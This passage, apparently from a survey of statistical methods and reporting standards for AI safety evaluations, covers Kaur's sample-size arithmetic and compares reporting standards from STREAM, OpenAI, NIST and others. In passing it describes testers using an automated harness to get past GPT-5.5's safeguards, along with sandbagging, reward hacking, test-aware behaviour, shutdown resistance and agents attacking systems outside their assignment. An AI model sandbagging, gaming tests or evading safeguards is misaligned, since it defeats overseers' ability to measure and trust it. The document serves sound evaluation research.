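| 0.5% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
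| 0.01% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

A clean result and a single harm carry equal weight as evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133% here. Below this rate, one harm is the stronger evidence. As harm gets rarer, a clean result barely changes the odds of elevated risk, while one harm still nearly doubles them.

Kaur's abstract describes a clean result above the crossing rate as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". This is misleading for the paper's main example, a harm rate of 1%. At that rate, a model with elevated risk would be expected to do harm about five times in 520 trials, so a single harm is also evidence for acceptable risk. A clean result outweighs a harm that is evidence of elevated risk only when p is between 0.133% and twice that rate, 0.267%. Kaur explains in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that p determines which conclusion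 a single harm supports.

A clean result is almost no evidence that a model can't produce a certain harm, because a model that can produce it but rarely does would usually pass too. One reproduced case shows almost conclusively that the model can produce the harm, provided that false positives are rare.

### Harms too rare to find

Kaur assumes that a benchmark can feasibly contain at most 100,000 trials. Even a clean result on a benchmark that large can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms suspected to be this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit, because nobody has reliable rates for such dangers.

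The limit applies to ordinary sampling, and testers with access to a model's internals can do better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from a modified copy of a model that gives harmful answers more often than the original, then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original is to give it relative to the copy. An answer that is a thousand times less likely from the original counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

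This method estimated harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of finding nothing. The estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. For a request with a rate of 1 in 10,000, those samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the check on that request's estimate is weak. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but this doesn't show that the advantage grows as harm gets rarer. To use it, outside testers would also need far more access to a commercial model than they usually get.

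### Related tasks and effective sample size

These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark developers often write many tasks from one template or place them in one environment. An agent that handles one of these tasks safely is more likely to handle the others safely, so each additional task adds less information than an independent one would.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

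design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, the trials are independent. If it is 1, all trials in a group have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 3.4, which reduces 520 trials to about 153.

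*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested an agent's memory on 36 facts, ten times each, and found a correlation of 0.077 between runs on the same fact. The resulting design effect was 1.69, so the 360 runs carried about as much information as 213 independent ones. A difference between two groups of runs was just statistically significant before correcting for this correlation, but the corrected confidence interval included zero. The paper's preferred method is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole facts with all their runs and recalculates the result each time.

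The effective sample size is only a rough guide for null results. Suppose an agent passes all 240 cases in AgentDojo's office environment, which are split evenly among 6 attacker goals, with 40 cases each. Suppose also that cases sharing a goal have a correlation of 0.1, which is Kaur's illustrative value and not a measurement of AgentDojo. The design effect is then 4.9 and the effective sample size is 49.

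| Calculation | Chance of a clean result at a true harm rate of 1% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 240 independent trials | 9% | 1.2% |
| Beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1 | 39% | 3.2% |
| 49 independent trials | 61% | 5.9% |

The beta-binomial model gives each group its own harm rate, drawn from a common distribution. Compared with the bound from this model, ignoring the grouping gives a bound that is much too low, while treating the effective sample size of 49 as the number of trials gives one that is too high. Kaur therefore asks teams to publish the exact bound for the actual number of trials alongside one from a model of the grouping, and not to calculate an exact bound from the effective sample size. Even the beta-binomial bound is probably too low here, because the cases also share user tasks, one environment and one attack text.

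The right correction also depends on what a team wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analysed 25,028 records of partial reasoning from 500 questions and found an effective sample size of 812 by one measure and about 1,300 by another. For repeated runs of one system, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extended the beta-binomial approach and used five trials per task to closely match results from 80. A team that has already repeated each task a few times may therefore be able to estimate the variation without running many more trials.

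### Claude 2 and the unit of counting

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the choice of unit changes a claim. According to Kaur, the card reports 328 prompts, four of which led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The rate per response is more relevant to a claim about deployment, because users receive responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts was counted because at least one of its responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses. The five responses to a prompt also aren't independent. According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the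 four prompts were affected.

The share of requests that lead to at least one harmful answer also grows with the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always gave its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful one. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had led to at least one. Both figures are shares of requests, not of answers, and a reader needs the number of samples to interpret either of them.

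An agent test has even more possible units, including the tool call, the run, the task and the session. If a benchmark runs each of its 240 tasks five times, and an agent leaks data in one run on each of 10 tasks, the leak rate is 4.2% of tasks but 0.8% of runs. Anthropic describes testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another model reviewed for misleading behaviour. A session resembles a user's experience more closely than a single response does, but a reader would need to know how many distinct scenarios the sessions came from to judge how independent they are.

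### Attack success and adaptive campaigns

A failed attack isn't necessarily good evidence of safety, even if the attack often succeeds against unsafe models. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a test procedure produces harm if the model has elevated risk, and q₀, the same chance if the risk is acceptable. One clean trial then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

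| Success on a model with elevated risk (q₁) | Success on a model with acceptable risk (q₀) | One clean trial divides the odds of elevated risk by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 (no evidence) |

All three procedures have the same attack success rate on unsafe models. The last might use a grader that labels nearly everything harmful, so a rare clean result would be an accident of grading. The percentages are illustrative. Kaur's table caption exaggerates the contrast by putting the difference in evidence at two orders of magnitude. The table gives 3.17 bits for one trial of the 90/10 procedure and 2.92 bits for five trials of the 90/85 procedure, so the 90/10 procedure provides about five times as much evidence per trial.

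A team can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Estimating q₀ requires a model known to be safe, which is harder to find. If the team can only put an upper limit on q₀, the formula gives a minimum for the strength of the evidence. If the tested model behaves better when it suspects a test, the estimate of q₁ may be too high for that model, and a clean result is then weaker evidence than calculated.

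In an adaptive campaign, testers choose each attempt based on the model's earlier responses. A campaign of a hundred attempts counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on those before it. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed and no information carried over from the first. Counting every attempt as a trial would multiply the apparent evidence by the number of attempts. The same applies to an automated attacker that improves its text over many agent runs.

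### The ladder of claims

Kaur's ladder gives the number of independent, clean trials that each claim requires, with r = 0.5:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a stated 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of elevated risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
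| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Researchers can always make the first claim, but it may be very weak. Ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26%. The 5% claim uses the same calculation in reverse, since the upper bound falls to 1% at 299 clean trials.

AgentHarm has 440 cases, made up of four variants of each of 110 requests. Suppose a team scored every run as harmful or harmless and found no harm. At a harm rate of 1%, the team would appear to meet the 5% claim but not the tenfold claim. If the correlation between variants were 0.5, however, the design effect would be 2.5 and the effective sample size 176, enough only to halve the odds. If all four variants of a request always had the same outcome, the team would have 110 independent trials and could report only an upper bound. At a harm rate of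 0.1%, even 440 independent trials wouldn't halve the odds.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more trials than supporting a claim about a single model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 22.6%.

### The reporting template

Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and type of harm. The main ones, adapted to an agent benchmark, are:

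| Field | Entry for an agent benchmark |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | The forbidden outcome, and who or what is supposed to cause it |
| Procedure and trial unit | Fixed tasks or an adaptive campaign; whether a trial is a run, a task or a campaign |
| Trials and harms | Exact counts in the same unit |
| Repetition and grouping | Runs per task, and the tasks that share a template, attack text or environment |
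| Correlation and effective sample size | An estimate from the runs, or an upper limit on the correlation |
| Upper bounds | The exact bound, and one that accounts for the grouping |
| Minimum detectable effect and power | The smallest difference the team wanted to detect, fixed in advance, and the chance of detecting it |
| Success rates q₁ and q₀ | The results on reference models, with the models named |
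| Evidence and threshold | The likelihood ratio, the threshold τ and the reasons for it |
| Supported claim | The strongest claim on the ladder that the test supports |

The original template needs a change before an agent benchmark can use it. It calculates the effective sample size from m, which it defines as the number of responses per prompt. A team that ran each task once would enter 1 and make no correction for related tasks, even if all its tasks came from a few task templates. Agent benchmarks need the definition used elsewhere in the paper, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts.

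The label on the power field, "observed power", is also confusing. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains that calculating power after a test adds nothing to its p-values, and reports the minimum detectable effect instead. Kaur requires teams to choose this effect before the test, which avoids the problem if they comply.

Few developers publish these entries, although most require no new measurements. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harms and trials, and none with information about how the trials were related.

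### How well the argument holds

In the formula, p is the harm rate that the team wants to rule out, so the team can choose it by deciding what would be unacceptable. Kaur sometimes describes p as the actual rate for a type of harm, which makes the test seem circular, as if the team needed to know the rate before measuring it. The actual rate only affects how likely the test is to come out clean. The number of trials needed also depends on the acceptable rate. If p is 1%, lowering the acceptable rate from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces the trials needed for a tenfold shift from 458 to 255. A team should therefore set both rates before the test and publish them.

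The independence assumption is a more serious weakness, especially for campaigns. Under Kaur's illustrative rates of 90% and 10%, five clean campaigns would divide the odds of elevated risk by 9⁵, or about 59,000. This assumes that an unsafe target resembles the reference model closely enough for each campaign to have an independent 90% chance of success. If 5% of unsafe models have a weakness that the procedure never finds, five clean campaigns divide the odds by only about 12, and further repetitions don't help. Kaur acknowledges the related problem that a model may recognise the test and then follow one strategy throughout, but still lists five campaigns as worth 15.85 bits.

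The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur states that its mathematics is elementary and that the underlying bound dates from 1983. Readers can verify the sample sizes with a pocket calculator. The claim that current benchmarks work for common harms but not for rare ones needs more caution, because it depends on assumed harm rates and none of the eight suites tests agents. One suite is a multiple-choice test, and another is a set of 250 harmless prompts for measuring excessive refusal. The template is a reasonable proposal, but the paper contains no completed example to show whether teams can estimate q₀ in practice.

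### A benchmark's own tasks and the wider class

A harm rate can describe only the tasks in a benchmark or all tasks of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

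Suppose an agent always does harm on 4 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and never on the other 96. Every run of the benchmark gives a harm rate of exactly 4%, so the rate on these tasks is certain. But if the 100 tasks are a random sample from a wider class, the exact 95% confidence interval for the harm rate across that class runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. Narrowing that interval requires new tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.

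For n tasks with k runs each, the variance of the average is

- W/(nk) for the benchmark's own tasks
- (B + W/k)/n for the wider class

where W is the average variance between runs of the same task and B is the variance between tasks. Additional runs reduce W/k but leave B unchanged.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. NIST's summary page, *New Report*, explains that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also shows that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. A report that gives an error margin should therefore state which kind of accuracy the margin applies to.

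The report recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. The AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one set than on the other. In a safety test, the same harm rate could come from a few tasks that always go wrong or from many that occasionally do, and the developer would need to respond differently in each case.

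Keller and colleagues didn't test agents, and benchmark tasks usually aren't a random sample. Developers write or select them for a purpose, so the wider class of tasks they're meant to represent is mainly an assumption. Even a good estimate for that class wouldn't be an estimate for actual use. As Kaur shows, zero harms on a set of test prompts put no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test to deployment. A model might fail only on requests that are very rare in the test but very common in use.

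Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the user requests. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though their developers never meant them to. The comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton response to a different NIST draft, covers agents and draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It describes its findings as preliminary but consistent with reports from the field that agents do worse in deployment than their benchmark results suggest.

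## Reporting standards from researchers, developers and governments

AI developers usually publish the results of dangerous-capability tests in a model report, also called a system card, and cite them as evidence that a new model is safe enough to release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these reports reveal too little about how the developer ran the tests, what it found and how it used the results to judge the risk.

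In its 2025 report on its o3 model, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It didn't say what scores would have shown that o3 had crossed that threshold. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its judgement, but readers couldn't check them.

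One of the tests was a modified version of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but its scores can no longer be compared with other ProtocolQA results. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them well.

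A low score can also be hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or a safeguard may have blocked it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, and later about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

### STREAM

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist has 28 questions in six groups:

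| Group | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat concerned; the results that would rule the capability in or out; an example item with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of items; the origin of the grading criteria; who or what did the grading, and how it was checked |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
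| Performance | Representative scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed on the test, or why a human comparison isn't suitable and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence; what would falsify it; forecasts; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

Some questions are alternatives, so 23 apply to a test that uses a model as its grader and includes a human baseline. Developers can use the questions as a template, and outsiders can use them as a rubric to score a report criterion by criterion.

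Answering the questions about ruling a capability in or out would have addressed the gap in the o3 report. Teams that test agent safety could answer them too. Before testing an agent for data leaks, a team might write that more than five leaks in 500 runs would count against releasing it. Readers could then see whether the team followed its criterion.

STREAM assesses the report, not the test, so a careful description of a poor test could still score well. It also doesn't cover red-teaming or studies that measure how much a model helps people with a task. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to cybersecurity and other fields. For agents, the checklist would need several additions, because it has no separate entries for the environment image, library versions or crashed runs. It asks for one example response, so a developer could complete the checklist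 without releasing the other runs.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, and all three had gaps. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse. Much of the missing information seems practical to publish, since at least one competitor had already published some of it.

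STREAM covers the people doing the testing in less detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access to the model. It proposes a card with six headings: the auditor's identity, the evaluation's scope, the methods, the auditor's access to resources, process integrity and review arrangements.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

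In May 2026 OpenAI published guidance for outside organisations that test frontier models. It asks evaluators to state which kind of claim their test is meant to support, and to choose the harness accordingly:

| Claim | Appropriate harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | The harness, tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
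| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker concerned | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, its harness and its budget |

GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this scheme. Its score of 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness supports a claim about what Astra can do, and its score of 62.7% under the Standard harness supports a comparison with other models.

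The token budget also limits capability claims. In a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, a success costs an attacker about $250 on average, which may be cheap despite the low success rate.

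OpenAI wants people who test safeguards to match the attacker's resources. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way past the safeguards and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the bypass into each interaction and kept it in place when the model blocked a request. A test with single prompts would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simpler attacks.

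Evaluators should also look for five problems that can distort a score:

- **Reward hacking:** the model earns credit through a shortcut.
- **Refusals:** the model declines tasks that were meant to measure its ability.
- **Contamination:** the model saw the tasks or answers in training, or can find them during the test.
- **Broken problems:** faulty grading or missing files make a task unfair or impossible.
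- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately does worse than it could.

OpenAI's sandbagging test shows how a model's reasoning can weaken the evidence from its score. Apollo, an outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered nearly everything correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control samples. The result is some evidence against sandbagging, though the model might behave differently if it didn't suspect a test.

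OpenAI has an interest in these rules because evaluators will apply them to its models. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test OpenAI models, and names the open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. Testing OpenAI's models in Codex makes sense because customers use it, but as a shared harness it could favour models that OpenAI developed to work with it. In HarnessAudit, GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex than in OpenClaw, though it also committed more violations. Adding a second harness would reduce the risk of a biased comparison. Testing models at their strongest, as OpenAI advises, raises measured dangers as well as measured skills, so that advice doesn't simply favour OpenAI.

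The more important gap for agent safety is that OpenAI, in a footnote, leaves aside claims about misalignment and propensity, meaning what a model tends to do of its own accord. A prompt injection test fits the safeguards category, but a test of whether an agent resists shutdown fits none of the three categories. OpenAI writes that more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. Its later experiments on agents that attack systems outside their assignment show that the effect can be large.

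### NIST AI 800-2

The US government's draft, AI 800-2, is broader than STREAM because it covers automated benchmarks on any subject, for both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, drew on its own tests of frontier models. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

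Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is the most detailed public response on agents. It gives its signatories' views and describes many of the draft's practices. The draft recommends that evaluators document the settings of the test protocol and consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as averages. It also recommends quantifying the uncertainty from random variation in a model's answers and from the choice of tasks, and warns that a calculated margin of error may not include the effects of prompt wording or the test environment.

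In its guidance on sharing data, the draft recommends releasing transcripts but lists this as an emerging practice. It separately recommends qualifying claims, which is close to publishing each result with the strongest claim it can support.

The Princeton researchers support both recommendations and want NIST to go further. They had a language model check full agent transcripts against explicit rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before acting, and quote the evidence for each violation. On tau-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. A final score alone would not have revealed this, so they argue that releasing transcripts is necessary for checking an agent's safety and also helps others reproduce results.

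Their main criticism is that the draft concentrates on capability and gives too little attention to reliability, which they divide into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated
- robustness to rephrased instructions, altered data and technical faults
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, which includes how severe its failures are

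An average success rate can hide how consistent an agent is. One agent might always complete the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both would score about 70%, but the second would complete a given task five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A developer could keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it fails, but the second might fail on any task. The researchers, who ran each task five times in their own study, therefore ask for repeated runs and for the variation on each task.

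The researchers also report that reliability improved only marginally in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call this finding preliminary because it comes from their own framework and a limited set of benchmarks. Measuring reliability also makes grading errors more damaging. If an agent is confident in a correct answer but the answer key is wrong, the agent appears overconfident. When the researchers removed tau-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

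NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Documents from July still cite the draft, and an early September list of NIST publications includes AI 800-3 but no final AI 800-2. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November it opened another draft for comment, about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. NIST announced that draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

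### The International Network's best practice

NIST's draft also influenced an international document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to NIST (2026), the Network's members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

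The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It asks them to keep full logs of the tested model and of any model used as a judge, and to record:

- the model version and the provider
- the commit hash of the evaluation code
- the inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration
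- whether safeguards were on or off

Each log should also have a label showing whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test. This makes it harder to mistake a promising trial run for the reported result.

The Network recommends giving each evaluation a version number that distinguishes design changes from bug fixes. METR's March 2026 correction would have received a new number under this scheme.

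The document is stricter about tuning than many benchmark papers. A team that adjusts its prompts or settings should do so on different tasks from those used for the published score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using a few tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. These proportions suit large question sets better than small agent benchmarks. With 100 tasks, only 20 to 30 would remain for the final test. If the agent caused no harm in them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate would be 13.9% with 20 tasks or 9.5% with 30, compared with 3.0% for all 100. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. A team with a small benchmark could tune on a separate set of tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

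The document's scope formally excludes agent tests, red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the design of scaffolds and sandboxes. It still tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out.

Canada's AI Safety Institute published a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also asks them to give a confidence interval for almost every result. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

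The post compares this score with another model's 87 and concludes that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. This is right for 100 questions, but checking whether intervals overlap is not a reliable test in general. With 1,000 questions and scores of 83% and 87%, the intervals would still overlap slightly, yet a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.01. Evaluators who claim that one agent is safer than another should therefore publish an interval for the difference between their scores.

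### The standards compared

The table shows what each document requires or advises evaluators to do about seven items. "Required" means the item is one of the standard's criteria, "advised" means the document recommends it, and "absent" means the document does neither. None of the documents is legally binding.

| Item | STREAM | OpenAI | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Required | Advised, but only as "the model" | Advised | Advised |
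| Decoding settings | Required only as part of the elicitation methods | Advised for reasoning effort and token budget | Advised | Advised |
| Harness version | Absent | Advised for the harness, absent for its version | Advised, through the code's commit hash | Absent |
| Raw runs | Required for one example only | Absent | Advised to keep, absent for publication | Absent |
| Failure counts | Absent | Advised for refusals | Advised to sort failures by type, absent for publishing counts | Absent |
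| Uncertainty | Required | Absent | Advised | Advised |
| Statement of limits | Required, as conditions that would falsify the conclusion | Advised | Advised | Advised |

NIST's draft, which the Network's document builds on, also advises documenting settings, reporting uncertainty and qualifying claims. Its recommendation to release transcripts goes further than anything in the table.

The documents agree most on naming the model and stating the limits of a result. They are weakest on reporting the raw runs and how failed runs were counted, although a reader needs both to rescore a test. Proposals from researchers fill these gaps. Rollout cards contain the runs and a list of what the score left out, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest reports failures by cause. No document in the table calls for an effective sample size, which is part of Kaur's template. A team that wants others to be able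 to check an agent result would therefore have to combine several standards.

OpenAI's text omits statistical uncertainty, which is surprising given how detailed it is. Its validity checks can reveal that a score is misleading, but not how much the score would vary if someone repeated the test.

### Legal force and adoption

NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and neither STREAM nor the guidance from the Network and ISED comes with any power of enforcement. Some of this guidance may later become formal standards. A separate NIST draft on documenting datasets and models is meant to enter the private standards process, which would produce another voluntary standard.

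EU rules have more force. The Network notes that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. A duty to demonstrate reproducibility does not amount to a duty to publish raw runs, because a developer can give evidence to a regulator without making it public.

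In 2025, *Audit Cards* found that most existing regulations and frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. The newer documents supply much of that guidance, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed what evaluators publish. The comparison with STREAM examined reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed, so it is only a baseline for measuring adoption. Kaur's July 2026 review of developer disclosures found that exact counts were still rare.

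Some evaluators follow parts of the standards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped write STREAM, says it discloses which model configurations it could test and states publicly when its access was insufficient. METR reported how its treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, as OpenAI's guidance recommends, but it had made such adjustments before the guidance appeared.

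Differences in format also slow adoption. Developers and researchers publish results on leaderboards, in model reports, in papers and on company blogs, often in incompatible formats. Developers also choose different tests, so two complete reports may have no benchmark in common. ISED expects evaluators to use shared templates more often and points to one from CAISI, but warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

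### Burden and confidentiality

Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from several internal and outside teams. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard would help because teams wouldn't have to work out what to include each time, and they provide a three-page template. For agent tests, a manifest like Moghadasi and Ghaderi's can also automate much of the work.

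Even with automation, a person still has to justify the choice of benchmark, check the grader and read transcripts, and repeated runs cost money. Small outside evaluators may be unable to do everything, and the Network doesn't say which practices they should put first. ISED suggests making disclosure proportionate to the system's risk and potential impact. Recording the model version, settings, code commit and number of failed runs would be a sensible minimum for everyone, because it takes very little time compared with running the test.

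Confidentiality is a stronger objection because a full report could help attackers or spoil a test. ISED notes that evaluators may need to withhold datasets with dangerous content, methods for getting around safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. It recommends giving the public a general description, letting trusted bodies such as government institutes see sensitive material, and telling the developer about specific weaknesses so that it can fix them.

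The company Scale AI, which developed the chemistry benchmark DualChem with CAISSI, keeps the benchmark's 600 questions private so that models can't learn them. This protects the test but prevents outsiders from judging the questions. For such cases, ISED calls for evaluators to publish how they made and validated the dataset, with invented examples if necessary. STREAM calls for them to show the withheld details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

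Both replies depend on which reviewer the developer chooses and what that reviewer is free to write. A reviewer's statement is more useful if the report discloses what the reviewer saw, who paid for the review and whether the developer could veto the text. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. OpenAI's guidance makes all its recommended details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns" but doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is justified.

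Confidentiality is a much better reason for withholding some items than others. Transcripts can reveal exploits or test answers, but the dated model name, the temperature, the number of crashed runs or a confidence interval would probably not help an attacker. A developer that can't publish its transcripts can usually still publish these details.

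## One result written up in full

The report of an agent safety test can fit on about two pages. The following example is invented, including the model, Heron 2, and the benchmark, Back Office. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also uses two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", to explain how to report scores.

Back Office puts the agent in a simulated company with email, shared files and a payment system. Its 600 tasks come from 60 templates, each filled in ten times with different names, amounts and documents. There are 200 tasks in each of three categories, email, files and payments. A run is harmful if the agent sends confidential records outside the company, deletes files it was told to keep or makes an unauthorised payment. The team ran each task once. Twelve runs crashed, and the grader found harm in 6 of the other 588.

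### The record

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | heron-2-2026-08-11, requested directly from the provider; every response returned the same name |
| Run dates | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1; top-p 1; no seed available; medium reasoning effort; at most 8,000 output tokens per step; no fallback model |
| Harness | Commit 7c1e9a4; at most 40 steps per run; no retries |
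| Environment | Container image sha256:9f3a…21c8 |
| Grader | Version 1.0, a program, commit b20d5f1 |
| Reporting rule | Harmful runs divided by scored runs; crashed runs listed separately |
| Raw results | All 600 trajectories, including email attachments, in a public research repository under a DOI; manifest sha256:5d07…e94b |

A real report would print the digests in full.

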